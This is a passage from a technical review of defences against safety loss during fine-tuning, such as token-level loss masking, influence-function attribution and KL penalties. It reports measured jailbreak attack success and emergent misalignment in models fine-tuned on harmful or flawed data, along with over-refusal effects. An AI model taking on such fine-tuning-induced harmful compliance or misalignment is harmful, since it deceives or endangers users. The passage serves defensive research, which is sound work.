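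Matching on surprisal also requires enough unflagged tokens with similar surprisal. In a dataset of 100,000 response tokens, the least predictable fifth contains 20,000. If the flagged mask covers 14,000 of them, a surprisal-matched mask needs another 14,000, but only 6,000 are left. If the flagged mask covers 3,500, there are 16,500 to choose from. A small mask is therefore easier to test than a large one, such as the 40% mask used by Masud and Parvez. They matched only the number of tokens and trained one model per condition.

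Each run needs a measure of safety and a measure of task learning, such as accuracy on held-out discharge notes. The scores pass the test if masking the flagged tokens produces a safer model than the matched masks do, with about the same task learning. Masking the lowest-scoring tokens is a useful further check, and should make the model less safe than a random mask does. If masking the highest-scoring tokens has the same effect as masking the lowest-scoring ones, the scores may identify unusual tokens but not whether those tokens make the model more or less safe.

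The model trained with no mask has to be retrained too. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* reports a test on 50 facts that a fine-tuned model answered correctly. When the team retrained that model eight times without removing any data, it answered an average of only 86% correctly, with runs ranging from 80% to 92%. If they had compared a model retrained on less data with the original model's 100%, they would have wrongly attributed this 14-point drop to the removed data. The same mistake is easy to make in safety testing, for example by testing the masked model only on requests that the damaged model had already answered.

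### How many prompts and training runs

Suppose the true attack success rate is 20% with a random mask and 15% with the flagged mask. The number of independent prompts that each model must answer, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, \big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.2875}{0.0025} \approx 900$$

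HEx-PHI has 330 requests, so a test on it alone would have about a 40% chance of detecting this fall. Detecting a fall from 20% to 10% takes about 200 prompts. A fall from 2% to 1% also halves the rate, but detecting it takes about 2,300 prompts, which is a problem for emergent misalignment, where rates are often low.

Using the same prompts for both models can reduce these numbers. If the models behave differently on only 10% of prompts, a paired test needs about 310 prompts to detect the fall from 20% to 15%. Sampling many answers to the same question helps much less, because the answers tend to be alike. In the TAME test, the confidence interval for ordinary fine-tuning of Llama was based on 800 answers to eight questions, but it was about as wide as an interval from 85 independent answers.

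Testing on more prompts can't remove the variation between training runs. If attack success had a standard deviation of 3 points across runs that differ only in random seed, detecting a 5-point fall would take about seven runs per condition, even with unlimited prompts. The seven conditions (the flagged mask, the five random masks and no mask) would then need 49 runs.

The noise is worse for single items. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) recommends averaging the effect of removing one example over training runs with different random seeds, because a single retraining is too noisy. *LoRIF* (2026) reports doing this with GPT-2 small, an old model that takes little compute to train. For each of 50 seeds, the team trained one model on all the data and 50 more with one example left out, 2,550 runs in total. Runs with the same seed shared their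 starting weights and data order, which cancelled out much of the randomness. Pairing runs this way would also make tests of masks more sensitive.

### Tokens that can replace one another

As noted earlier, the effects of single tokens need not add up to the effect of a mask. Suppose a dataset teaches a model to comply through two tokens, "Sure" and "Absolutely", and either one is enough. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the weights on their losses, and let the attack success rate in percent be

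$$A = 5 + 55 \times \min(1, \; w_1 + w_2)$$

| Loss on "Sure" | Loss on "Absolutely" | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 60% |
| Masked | Kept | 60% |
| Kept | Masked | 60% |
| Masked | Masked | 5% |

Masking either token alone changes nothing, so each has an effect of zero by the leave-one-out definition. Masking both removes 55 points.

A gradient-based score can be too low or too high here. At the end of ordinary training, both weights are 1, and lowering either one slightly leaves $A$ at 60. Both scores are therefore zero, which implies that masking both tokens will do nothing. Computed at the start, where both weights are 0, the score is 55 points for each token. These add up to 110, twice the real damage.

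Two tokens can also depend on each other. If the model learned to comply only when it trained on both, masking either one would remove all 55 points, and the separate effects would again add up to 110.

The methods in *Bergson* assume that the effect of removing a set is roughly the sum of the effects of removing each member alone. The Shapley value avoids this assumption by averaging a token's effect over every possible removal order. In the example, each token has an effect of 0 if it is removed first and 55 if it is removed second, so each gets 27.5, and the two add up to the correct total of 55. But an exact calculation for only 20 tokens would take $2^{20}$ training conditions, or about a million.

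Researchers test sums of scores against retraining. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) describes drawing random subsets of the training data, retraining several times on each, and checking whether the summed scores rank the subsets correctly. A good result on random subsets may not carry over to a mask, because a mask removes the highest-scoring tokens together, and these are likely to be similar and so able to replace one another.

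Two further tests can reveal such redundancy. The first is to mask progressively larger shares of the flagged tokens. If small masks have no effect but a larger one prevents the damage, the tokens were probably substitutes for one another. The second is to keep the loss only on the flagged tokens. In the example, training on "Sure" alone still gives 60%, so the token can cause the damage even though masking it doesn't prevent it.

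### Early failures of influence functions

An early study found little reason to trust influence functions on language models. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li and colleagues (not the TOSS team) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 20 harmful examples mixed with 20, 60 or 230 benign ones. They checked whether the training example with the highest score for a harmful answer was itself harmful. With plain gradient dot products, it was harmful 95.0% of the time in the even mixture, 29.2% with 60 benign examples and 0.1% with 230, where a random pick would have been harmful 8% of the time. Comparing hidden states instead picked a harmful example at least 97.5% of the time in all three mixtures.

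The test was fair in one respect, because the harmful examples as a group did cause the damage. Fine-tuning on benign examples alone gave an attack success rate of 0.48%, compared with 90.48% for a mixture of benign and harmful examples.

The team gave three explanations, the first of which is error in approximating the inverse Hessian. Researchers add a damping term $\lambda$ to the Hessian before inverting it, and the team argues that the result is then close to a multiple of the identity matrix, which would make the curvature correction useless. Along a direction with curvature $h$, the damped inverse is $1/(h + \lambda)$, which is close to $1/\lambda$ only where $h$ is much smaller than $\lambda$. The argument is therefore persuasive for nearly flat directions but not for those with the highest curvature, where the correction matters most.

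The second explanation is that fine-tuning doesn't clearly converge. The influence scores were unstable from checkpoint to checkpoint, while the hidden-state method remained accurate.

The third argument, which the paper presents as the most fundamental problem, is that changes in the weights don't track changes in behaviour. Benign and harmful fine-tuning both moved the weights by a distance of 0.13, but benign fine-tuning changed attack success by 0.24 points and harmful fine-tuning changed it by 90.71. This is the weakest of the three arguments, because an influence function multiplies the change in weights by the gradient of a target. The score therefore depends on direction as well as distance, and two changes of equal length can have very different scores.

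Better methods have since reduced the first two problems. MAGIC, for example, was far more accurate than EK-FAC on GPT-2. For larger models, it is still unclear whether approximations that are feasible to compute are accurate enough. Jinesis AI Lab and EuroSafeAI, which use influence functions to study misaligned and biased outputs, describe this debate as unresolved.

### Deleting examples and rewriting them

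Masking is useful only if removing high-scoring text changes the model more than removing other text. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this for whole examples on four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They ranked the training examples with EK-FAC, selected 2.5% from each end of the ranking, then deleted them, doubled their weight or rewrote their responses. Every run started from the same base model and used the same data order.

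Most of the experiments concerned abstention, where a model declines to answer a question nobody can answer. Deleting or doubling examples had unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and other weights produced no consistent pattern. Rewriting the responses as abstentions or as confident answers moved the model strongly in the intended direction, and more than rewriting random examples did.

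They repeated the experiment for safety refusals on OLMo2-7B. Higher scores in the table mean safer behaviour.

| Change | Examples chosen | WildJailbreak | WildGuard | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.792 | 0.937 | 0.841 |
| Deleted | Predicted harmful | 0.784 | 0.932 | 0.825 |
| Deleted | Predicted helpful | 0.784 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| Deleted | Random | 0.763 | 0.921 | 0.806 |
| Rewritten as refusals | Predicted harmful | 0.831 | 0.947 | 0.838 |
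| Rewritten as refusals | Predicted helpful | 0.880 | 0.952 | 0.859 |
| Rewritten as refusals | Random | 0.795 | 0.917 | 0.844 |
| Rewritten to comply | Predicted harmful | 0.471 | 0.657 | 0.584 |
| Rewritten to comply | Predicted helpful | 0.334 | 0.514 | 0.416 |
| Rewritten to comply | Random | 0.346 | 0.677 | 0.631 |

Deleting the examples predicted to harm refusals gave slightly better scores than deleting random ones. But so did deleting the examples predicted to help refusals, which should have made the model less safe. There is therefore no sign that the ranking predicted the direction of the effect, though it would have looked mildly useful if random deletion had been the only control.

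Loss masking resembles deletion, so these results are a reason for caution about masking high-scoring tokens. Masking could still help, because token scores can separate the good and bad parts of an example, and 2.5% is a small share of the data.

The stronger results for rewriting don't confirm that the scores found the cause of the damage. Rewriting a response as a refusal gives the model a new example of refusing, which can strengthen refusals even if the original response never weakened them. Rewriting may still be a good remedy, but rewriting the "helpful" examples as refusals made the model worse on XSTest, a test for needless refusals, where its score fell from 0.516 to 0.252.

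Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, reported similar difficulties in July 2026. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and tried to remove seven behaviours, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. For most behaviours, deleting the top-ranked 10% or 25% of examples worked no better than deleting the same number at random, whichever attribution method they used. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase about feelings being valid, yet the model still used such phrases after they deleted 10% of the examples. Training only on programming problems also produced many of the behaviours, so they suspect that the model already had them and that almost any assistant-like data brings them out.

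Refusal was the exception. Removing the top-ranked examples reduced it, training on programming data alone didn't produce it, and adding the top-ranked quarter of the examples to the programming data restored it. The last result is a good example of the test that trains only on flagged data. But it concerns how a model learns to refuse, and the data that erodes refusal may be more spread out.

They also checked their methods on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 benign conversations. Each method removed 6,000 examples.

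| Method | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Change in activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe of activations | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

EK-FAC removed more of the risky examples than the activation method did, but the model retrained after EK-FAC filtering gave misaligned answers twice as often. Ranking methods by how many bad examples they find can therefore give the wrong order, and only retraining shows this. The judge's perfect result reflects how easy the harmful data was to recognise by reading.

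### Word overlap and the choice of target

A high score may mean only that a training example uses the same words as the target set. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* tested this by teaching a model invented facts and adding one-line decoys that copied the wording of the test question but concerned something else. On average, EK-FAC placed 59% of the true sources at the top of its ranking without the decoys and 6% with them. To test a safety score the same way, one could add harmless answers that reuse the vocabulary of the unsafe targets and see whether the tokens in those answers rank at the top.

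Overlap doesn't explain everything. Simple word matching beat attribution methods in several earlier tests of fact tracing. *DATE-LM* (2025) found the reverse with a benchmark that consistently corrupts the labels in the training data, so that shared words no longer reveal the source. Removing the examples that attribution methods found also changed the model's answers most. Grosse and colleagues had also found that influential text in large models tends to be related by meaning rather than by keywords.

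A model might not rely on the text that states a fact. In the retraining test on 50 facts, removing every training example labelled as a source lowered accuracy by only 9 points, while removing the same number of examples chosen by an improved version of EK-FAC lowered it by 46 points. Removing the EK-FAC examples also lowered accuracy on related facts by about 14 points, so part of the effect came from removing a general pattern of answering. A safety mask could have similar side effects, which is a reason to measure behaviours outside the target set.

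The ranking can also change with the target. When Kowal and colleagues compared Concept Influence with ordinary influence functions, the scores correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four datasets. TOSS has a similar weakness, as it did worse than an undefended model when its harmful scoring model was trained on too few examples. A simple check is to split the target set in half, score the tokens with each half and compare the rankings. If they differ, the target set is probably too small or too varied.

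### Scores that change during training

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) argues that influence can change sign and peak sharply when a model moves between stages of learning, and reports such changes for single tokens in language models. A token might weaken refusals early in fine-tuning but have no effect, or the opposite effect, later.

There is also a simpler problem with scores computed at the end. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss contains a factor that shrinks as the model learns the token:

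$$\nabla\big(-\log p\big) = (1 - p) \, \nabla\Big(-\log \frac{p}{1-p}\Big)$$

Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "Sure" from 0.02 to 0.95. The factor $1 - p$ falls from 0.98 to 0.05, so the token's gradient at the end of fine-tuning may be about twenty times smaller than it was when the damage happened. Measuring gradients at the end can therefore make the tokens that the model learned best look the least influential.

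Dropping this factor, which means taking the gradient of the negative log-odds instead, improved the results of the retraining test on facts. Removing the selections made with EK-FAC now lowered accuracy by 44 points, up from 30. The new score no longer describes the gradient that training uses at that moment, so it is best seen as a correction for computing scores too late in training. Adding up scores from several checkpoints solves this more directly but takes more computation.

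Scores computed on one model may also be wrong for another. In one case, one model's gradients ranked insecure code in the wrong order for another model's answers. A failed test can therefore mean that the scores were computed on the wrong model or at the wrong time, and the pattern of results often suggests which.

| Sign of failure | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| A random mask with the same number of tokens works as well | The model trained on less, or the difference is noise between runs |
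| The flagged mask beats that random mask but not one matched for surprisal | The scores mostly measure how unexpected a token is |
| It does no better than a mask matched for position | The scores mostly found the openings of responses |
| It does no better than a mask with the same number of tokens in each response | The scores found bad responses but not the bad tokens in them |
| Safety recovers but the model hasn't learned the task | The mask prevented learning in general |
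| Masking the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens has the same effect | The scores don't predict the direction of the effect |
| Small masks do nothing and a larger one suddenly works | The tokens can replace one another |
| High-scoring tokens share names or phrases with the target answers | Word overlap |
| The two halves of the target set give different rankings | The target set is too small or too varied |
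| The ranking changes from one checkpoint to the next | Influence changed during training, or the model had already learned the tokens |
| The mask works on the scoring model but not on another | The scores are specific to one model |
| Attack success falls but harmless requests get more refusals | The model became more cautious about everything |

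## Estimating the cost on large datasets

Researchers have run most token-scoring methods on thousands of examples, but a large fine-tuning dataset can hold around a million. Most of the scores would still be practical to compute at that size because they need only a few forward passes. Calculating a separate gradient for every token would take hundreds of times as much compute.

### A budget in forward passes

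Suppose a dataset has a million answers of 500 tokens each, with prompts short enough to ignore, and the model has 8 billion parameters. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, a multiplication and an addition. Reading the whole dataset once therefore takes

$$2 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (5 \times 10^8) = 8 \times 10^{18}$$

operations. A data-centre GPU such as Nvidia's H100 might manage $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, about 40% of its advertised peak. At that speed the pass takes 20,000 seconds, or about 5.6 GPU-hours, and eight GPUs would finish it in 42 minutes.

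A backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. Half of that work carries the gradient back through the layers, and the other half computes a gradient for each weight. LoRA avoids most of the second half because it leaves the original weights fixed.

| Procedure | Equivalent forward passes | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring with two trained models (TOSS) | 2 | 11.1 |
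| Scoring with an update at three scales (TAME) | 3 | 16.7 |
| KL penalty, per epoch | 1 | 5.6 |
| LoRA fine-tuning, per epoch | 2 | 11.1 |
| Full fine-tuning, per epoch | 3 | 16.7 |
| Separate backward pass for every token | 1,000 | 5,600 |

The last row assumes 500 backward passes per answer, each covering the whole answer. The loss on a token depends only on the text up to that point, so a careful implementation could cover only half the answer in the average pass, reducing the total to about 2,800 GPU-hours. Computing gradients only for LoRA weights would halve that again, to 1,400. If the target direction is already known, the two-forward-pass approximation described earlier scores every token in 11.1 GPU-hours.

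The scoring models also need training. Li and colleagues trained theirs for two epochs with LoRA. At 8 billion parameters, training the harmful model on 1,300 harmful examples of 500 tokens would take under two minutes, and training the task model on 100,000 examples would take about 2.2 GPU-hours. TOSS would take about 13 GPU-hours in total. Two rounds of TOSS-Pro would add two more passes with the updated harmful model, or 11.1 GPU-hours, plus a little training. The task model's scores don't change, so they only need to be computed once.

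TAME takes little compute only if the damaged model already exists. Otherwise, two epochs of LoRA training on the full dataset add 22.2 GPU-hours, for a total of 38.9. The quarter-strength pass, one of three scoring passes, is optional because Masud and Parvez use it only as a check. They also found that a sample of 1,000 examples gave almost the same estimate of how concentrated the scores are, with the top 5% of tokens holding 32.3% of the total positive score instead of 32.4%. A developer who already has a damaged model could therefore check in about one GPU-minute whether a few tokens dominate, before scoring the other 999,000 examples.

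A KL penalty has no scoring stage, but it adds compute to every epoch. Kaczér and colleagues get the reference model's predictions from one extra forward pass with the LoRA addition switched off, which adds about 50% to the compute for a LoRA epoch. Saving the predictions for later epochs isn't practical because they would fill about 128 TB, given a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and two bytes per probability.

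Some defences need less compute than TOSS, but Li and colleagues found that two of them didn't work on their heavily contaminated data. On HEx-PHI, where an undefended model would have a win rate of 50%, TOSS scored 87.54%. SafetyLock, which adjusts a fine-tuned model's activations without further training, scored 50.34%, and Circuit Breakers, which retrains the model to move its activations away from harmful directions, scored 44.00%. Both alternatives depend heavily on their settings, so better tuning might have helped them, but TOSS seems worth a few extra GPU-hours on data like this.

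### Estimates and measured times

Real systems also spend time loading data, moving it between devices and compressing gradients. The table compares the operation count with published times for embedding whole examples. The comparison assumes that SimpleLoRIF examples have 500 tokens each and that every LoRIF example reaches the length limit.

| Run | Estimated GPU-hours | Measured GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
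| SimpleLoRIF, 0.6B model, 939,343 examples | 0.5 | 8.1 |
| LoRIF, 7B model, 2.2 million examples of up to 1,024 tokens | 66 | 68–72 |
| LoRIF, 70B model, 3.8 million examples of up to 512 tokens | 568 | 360–400 |

The estimates are good for the large models. The 70B run took less time than predicted, probably because many examples were shorter than the limit and because the method never forms the full weight gradients. But Reddy and colleagues' run with the 0.6B model took 61 minutes on eight H100s, about 16 times the estimate. That is more GPU time than the budget allows for processing a similar amount of text with a model 13 times as large. A small model probably does too little arithmetic at each step to use such a GPU fully, so switching to a smaller model may save much less time than its parameter count suggests.

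Scoring partial responses with a guardrail takes longer. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* reports 0.43 minutes for 100 harmful examples on eight A40 GPUs, with a new score after every five words. Scaled linearly, a million examples would take about 72 hours on the same machine, or 573 GPU-hours. This estimate is weak because it extrapolates from a 26-second run, and the A40 is slower than the H100. However, counting operations also gives a large number. A 500-token answer has roughly 375 words, so it needs 75 checks, each covering half the answer on average. That equals about 38 full passes per answer, or about 53 GPU-hours for a million examples with a 2-billion-parameter guardrail on H100s.

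Most of this computation is repeated, because each check reprocesses the text before it. Caching the guardrail's intermediate results for that text would avoid much of the repetition. Developers can also save the finished scores and reuse them in every epoch. Scoring after every word would take five times as long, about 360 hours on the eight A40s. The team found that finer chunks raised the safety score by three or four points.

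### Storing gradients

SimpleLoRIF stores 64 numbers for each linear layer it uses. Four transformer blocks with seven linear layers each make 28 layers, so at two bytes per number an example takes

$$64 \times 28 \times 2 = 3{,}584 \text{ bytes}$$

With one rank-one record per example, all of Tulu 3 takes about 3.4 GB. Without the rank-one approximation, each layer would need 1,024 numbers and the dataset would take about 54 GB. Storing a rank-one record for every token, at 500 tokens an example, would take 1.7 TB.

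A rank-one record may also be a poor summary of a token's gradient. In a linear layer, the contribution from one position is exactly rank one, but masking a token removes the gradient of that token's loss, which is a sum of contributions from many positions. A developer could therefore store one position's contribution compactly and exactly and still not have the gradient that masking removes.

Even for whole examples, the rank-one approximation discards a lot. *LoRIF* reports that it keeps only 31% to 39% of the squared size of the compressed gradients in a 7B model, and 55% to 74% in a 70B model. Storing GPT-2 small's compressed gradients in full raised the correlation between predicted and actual retraining results from 0.21 to 0.35, but increased storage from 17 GiB to 2,298 GiB.

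At larger scales, LoRIF stored 81 to 647 GiB of data for the 7B model and 334 to 1,335 GiB for the 70B model, depending on how strongly the gradients were compressed. Once this data was stored, matching 1,000 new outputs against the whole dataset took between 36 seconds and 14 minutes, which helps when investigating many different behaviours. However, keeping a separate record for each of up to 1,024 tokens could increase even the smallest store to about 83,000 GiB.

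A developer with a single fixed target doesn't need to store gradients. *Bergson* describes an option that computes each gradient, compares it with the target and keeps only the score. Half a billion scores at two bytes each take 1 GB, and the final mask needs only one bit per token, or 63 MB. However, a new target requires another gradient pass over the dataset.

MAGIC has a different storage problem because it works backwards through the whole training run. For a run of $N$ steps, the original algorithm needs computation proportional to $N \log N$ and disk space proportional to $\log N$. Bergson adds a version that needs computation proportional to $N$ and disk space proportional to $\sqrt{N}$. With batches of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, as in Bergson's biosecurity study, 500 million tokens would take about 3,800 steps. Ignoring constant factors, the new version would store about 62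 checkpoints instead of 12 but do about a twelfth of the computation.

### Screening examples before scoring tokens

Ranking whole examples first and scoring tokens only in the worst of them saves little time with TOSS. If screening a million examples takes about 8 GPU-hours, as it did for Reddy and colleagues, and TOSS then scores the tokens in the worst 20%, the second stage takes 2.2 GPU-hours. The total is about 10 GPU-hours, compared with 11.1 for scoring every token in the dataset.

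Screening makes more sense before a method that needs a lot of compute. Keeping only 20% of the examples would cut separate backward passes from 5,600 GPU-hours to about 1,100, and guardrail scoring on the eight A40s from 72 hours to about 14.

The second stage can only find damaging tokens in the examples the first stage selects, so if those examples contain 70% of the damaging tokens, even a perfect token score will miss the other 30%. The first stage is especially likely to miss mixed responses. It may be better for the first stage to use a token score that takes little compute. Two forward passes could pick out the most suspicious 1% of tokens, and separate backward passes for those would take about 56 GPU-hours. This score would still miss some damaging tokens, but not because of other tokens in the same answer.

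Screening also changes what a masking percentage means. TOSS masks the top 10% of tokens in the whole dataset, which would be 50 million tokens here. If the screen passes on 20% of the examples, masking 50 million tokens would mask half of the tokens in those examples. Masking 10% of the tokens in those examples would mask 2% of the dataset.

### Smaller models and fewer layers

A 1-billion-parameter scoring model would in theory cut each forward pass from 5.6 GPU-hours to 0.7. For TOSS, that would save at most about 10 GPU-hours of scoring, which is less than one epoch of LoRA training on the 8B model takes, and the smaller model might choose the wrong tokens. Reddy and colleagues tried smaller embedding models and judged the loss of quality too great, although the 0.6B model they eventually used produced a filter that helped an 8B model.

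Using fewer layers saves time only for methods that need gradients. Reddy and colleagues stop the backward pass after the last four blocks, but the forward pass still runs through the whole network. In a model with 28 blocks, stopping early removes about 57% of the arithmetic. They measured a 91.53% speedup, partly because the freed memory allowed larger batches. TOSS and TAME need the model's final predictions, so they can't skip layers in this way.

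The choice of four blocks is also based on a test with mathematics problems. A behaviour that depends more on earlier layers might need more blocks, so a developer would have to check this with a safety target. Reading only the beginning of each example also saved time, but Reddy and colleagues rejected this shortcut because they thought it was unlikely to work on longer documents.

### Reusing a mask

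A mask is a list of token positions, so it can be reused for any model that divides the text the same way. Li and colleagues conclude that developers need to select tokens only once per tokenizer. Their evidence is mixed. On a 1B model, the mask from Llama-3-8B only slightly outperformed DSIR in HEx-PHI win rate (69.87% against 66.08%) and barely did so on Anthropic's harmful requests (66.49% against 66.03%). The lead on HEx-PHI was larger on a 3B model (66.89% against 52.63%).

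These tests didn't include a random mask or masks computed from the smaller models' own scores, so it is unclear how much protection the masks lost in the transfer. TAME's masks worked very well on smaller models, but the data contained only bad answers.

Both teams moved masks from a larger model to a smaller one. Using a smaller model to choose tokens for a larger one would save more compute. SimpleLoRIF provides some evidence that this could work, but only for whole examples rather than individual tokens.

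Models with different tokenizers might be able to share a mask by translating it through character positions. Masud and Parvez compared their Llama and Qwen scores by grouping tokens into spans of eight characters, and found a rank correlation of 0.72 over 256,000 positions. That is high enough to make a translated mask worth trying, but they didn't test one and computed a separate mask for each family.

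### The largest tests so far

Researchers have run attribution on much larger models when scoring whole examples than when scoring tokens. For each scoring method, the table lists the largest model and dataset it has been used on, and the largest model its developers retrained to check the scores.

| Method | Unit scored | Scoring model | Dataset | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRIF | Example | 70B | 3.8 million examples | 124M |
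| SimpleLoRIF | Example | 0.6B | 939,343 examples | 8B |
| TOSS | Token | 8B | 112,000 examples | 8B |
| TAME | Token | 8B | 6,849 examples | 1.5B |
| MAGIC | Token | 7B | 130 million tokens | 7B |

Reddy and colleagues also computed gradients with models of 24 and 32 billion parameters, but only for 12,000 code examples. Among methods that act during training, STAR-DSS was first tested on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and Liu and colleagues later included it in a comparison on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Kaczér and colleagues tested KL penalties on models with up to 32 billion parameters. IF-Guide scored a billion tokens of web text and applied its penalty to a 12-billion-parameter model, though it targeted toxic language.

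The 70B result shows that gradient attribution is possible at that size, but it provides little evidence about safety masks. LoRIF tested the large models by taking one extra training step on the highest-ranked examples, rather than retraining, and measuring how much more likely the target output became. For the 70B model, the average increase was 0.39%, compared with 0.18% for an earlier method. A single step can show that the chosen examples teach the output, but not that a model trained without them would behave differently.

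Retraining takes the most compute. The 49-run test described earlier would take about 540 GPU-hours per epoch on the million-example dataset with an 8B model and LoRA, roughly 50 times as much as scoring every token with two trained models. With a 70B model, it would take nearly 4,800 GPU-hours.

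## Choosing between masking tokens and staying close to a reference model

Masking relies on scores to identify harmful tokens, and those scores are noisy. Uniform regularisation avoids scoring by penalising the model, at every response token, for departing from the reference model's predictions. It works without knowing which tokens are harmful, but it also limits harmless learning.

### Removing a push or adding a pull

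The two training losses are

$$L_{\text{mask}} = \sum_t m_t \, \ell_t \qquad L_{\text{KL}} = \sum_t \big[\ell_t + \lambda D_t\big]$$

Here $m_t$ is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other, $D_t$ is the KL divergence of the fine-tuned model from the reference model at position $t$, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a training answer opens with "Sure", the reference model gives that token a probability $q$ of 0.02, and "I" is the only alternative. Let $p$ be the probability that the model in training now gives to "Sure". The ordinary loss pushes the logit of "Sure" up with a force of $1-p$, and the penalty pulls it down with a force of

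$$\lambda \, p(1-p)\left[\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}\right]$$

| Current probability of "Sure" | Push from the ordinary loss | Pull from a penalty of strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The penalty has no effect at the start, because the model being trained is still identical to the reference model. Once the model has changed, the penalty pushes it back toward the reference, and in this example that push balances the effect of the fine-tuning data at a probability of about 0.32.

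Masking "Sure" stops the first step from directly raising that token's probability. The probability can still rise, because training on other tokens changes the same weights, and nothing in the loss then counteracts the rise. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) report the same problem in *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking*, where they fine-tuned models on mathematics. They masked the tokens where the model was most uncertain or had moved furthest from its reference model, but its predictions at those positions kept drifting, so they added a KL penalty there.

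### A model with two parameters

A toy model shows what this difference can lead to. Let $a$ be a task parameter and $b$ a harm parameter. Both start at 0, and the training data pull both towards 1:

$$L = \tfrac12 (a-1)^2 + \tfrac12 (b-1)^2$$

The developer wants the model to learn all of the task ($a = 1$) and none of the harm ($b = 0$). A uniform penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(a^2 + b^2)$ makes both parameters settle at $1/(1+\lambda)$, so at $\lambda = 1$ the model learns half of the task and half of the harm.

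A perfect mask removes the second term of the loss, so $a$ reaches 1 and $b$ stays at 0. A mask that misses 20% of the harmful weight multiplies the second term by 0.2. The harm then grows more slowly, but the minimum is still at $b = 1$. Under gradient descent with very small steps, $a$ follows $1 - e^{-t}$ and $b$ follows $1 - e^{-0.2t}$, where $t$ is training time.

| Method | Task at $t=3$ | Harm at $t=3$ | Final task | Final harm |
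|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| Uniform penalty of 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Perfect mask | 0.95 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mask that misses 20% | 0.95 | 0.45 | 1 | 1 |
| The same mask with a uniform penalty of 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| The same mask with a penalty of 1 on harm only | 0.95 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.17 |

An imperfect mask can therefore appear to work after a short training run and fail after a long one. Adding even a weak penalty for moving away from the reference model caps the harm. Because the mask has already weakened the training signal towards harmful behaviour, the penalty limits that behaviour more than it limits learning of the task.

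In real models, task performance and harmful behaviour share parameters. If learning to open an answer with "1." both serves the task and weakens refusals, the same weight change produces both effects, and neither masking nor a KL penalty can allow the first while blocking the second. A KL penalty also applies uniformly over predictions rather than weights, so it resists weight changes that alter predictions on the training text but may barely penalise a change that affects only other prompts.

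### How much misalignment a uniform penalty prevents

The best evidence on uniform penalties comes from Kaczér and colleagues (ICML 2026), who fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B for one epoch on each of their four flawed datasets. At a penalty strength of 0.1, emergent misalignment fell from 25.29% to 2.21% on the legal data, from 19.75% to 1.58% on the medical data and from 26.25% to 2.04% on the security data. Incoherent answers also became rarer, falling from 22.67% to 2.25% on the legal data, so the models didn't become less misaligned by producing nonsense.

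They also tried other strengths. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions and to held-out questions on the subject of the training data ("in-domain").

| Strength | Code, general | Code, in-domain | Legal, general | Legal, in-domain | Medical, general | Medical, in-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.01 | 51.60 | 25.29 | 22.73 | 19.75 | 51.73 |
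| 0.01 | 1.08 | 52.50 | 23.50 | 22.10 | 15.38 | 53.43 |
| 0.03 | 0.54 | 50.23 | 18.38 | 19.57 | 10.25 | 52.53 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 25.69 | 2.96 | 9.20 | 1.58 | 35.77 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 7.46 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 6.60 |

Each of these results comes from a single run, and the two legal results at a strength of 0.1 (2.21% and 2.96%) give some idea of the noise.

Kaczér and colleagues treat a fall in in-domain misalignment as a drawback, because it means the model learned less from the training data. A clinic would be glad if its model gave less bad medical advice, but the same penalty would presumably have made equally unfamiliar good advice harder to learn. As with TAME, the question is whether the model avoided misalignment or just learned less.

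Whether the penalty can remove general misalignment while preserving in-domain behaviour seems to depend on the data. On insecure code, a strength of 0.03 removed most of the general misalignment and left the in-domain behaviour almost intact, but no strength did this on legal advice. At 0.1, though, general misalignment fell proportionally more than in-domain misalignment on every dataset, so the penalty was more selective than the two-parameter model suggests. This may be because an answer counts as misaligned only if its score falls below a cut-off. A model that has moved half as far might give far fewer than half as many misaligned answers.

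The size of the effect is a little puzzling, because in the "Sure" example a penalty of 0.1 would let the probability rise to about 0.998, which barely restrains it. This rough calculation suggests that the penalty in these experiments was stronger than its nominal value. This could happen if the code sums the penalty over tokens but averages the ordinary loss. A developer can't assume that the same value of $\lambda$ will have the same effect in a different codebase.

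A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, behaved similarly at the same setting. On the legal data, emergent misalignment fell from 40.83% to 5.83% and in-domain misalignment fell from 31.33% to 7.67%. On the medical data, emergent misalignment fell from 35.42% to 2.50% and in-domain misalignment fell from 64.33% to 37.67%.

### Tasks far from the reference model

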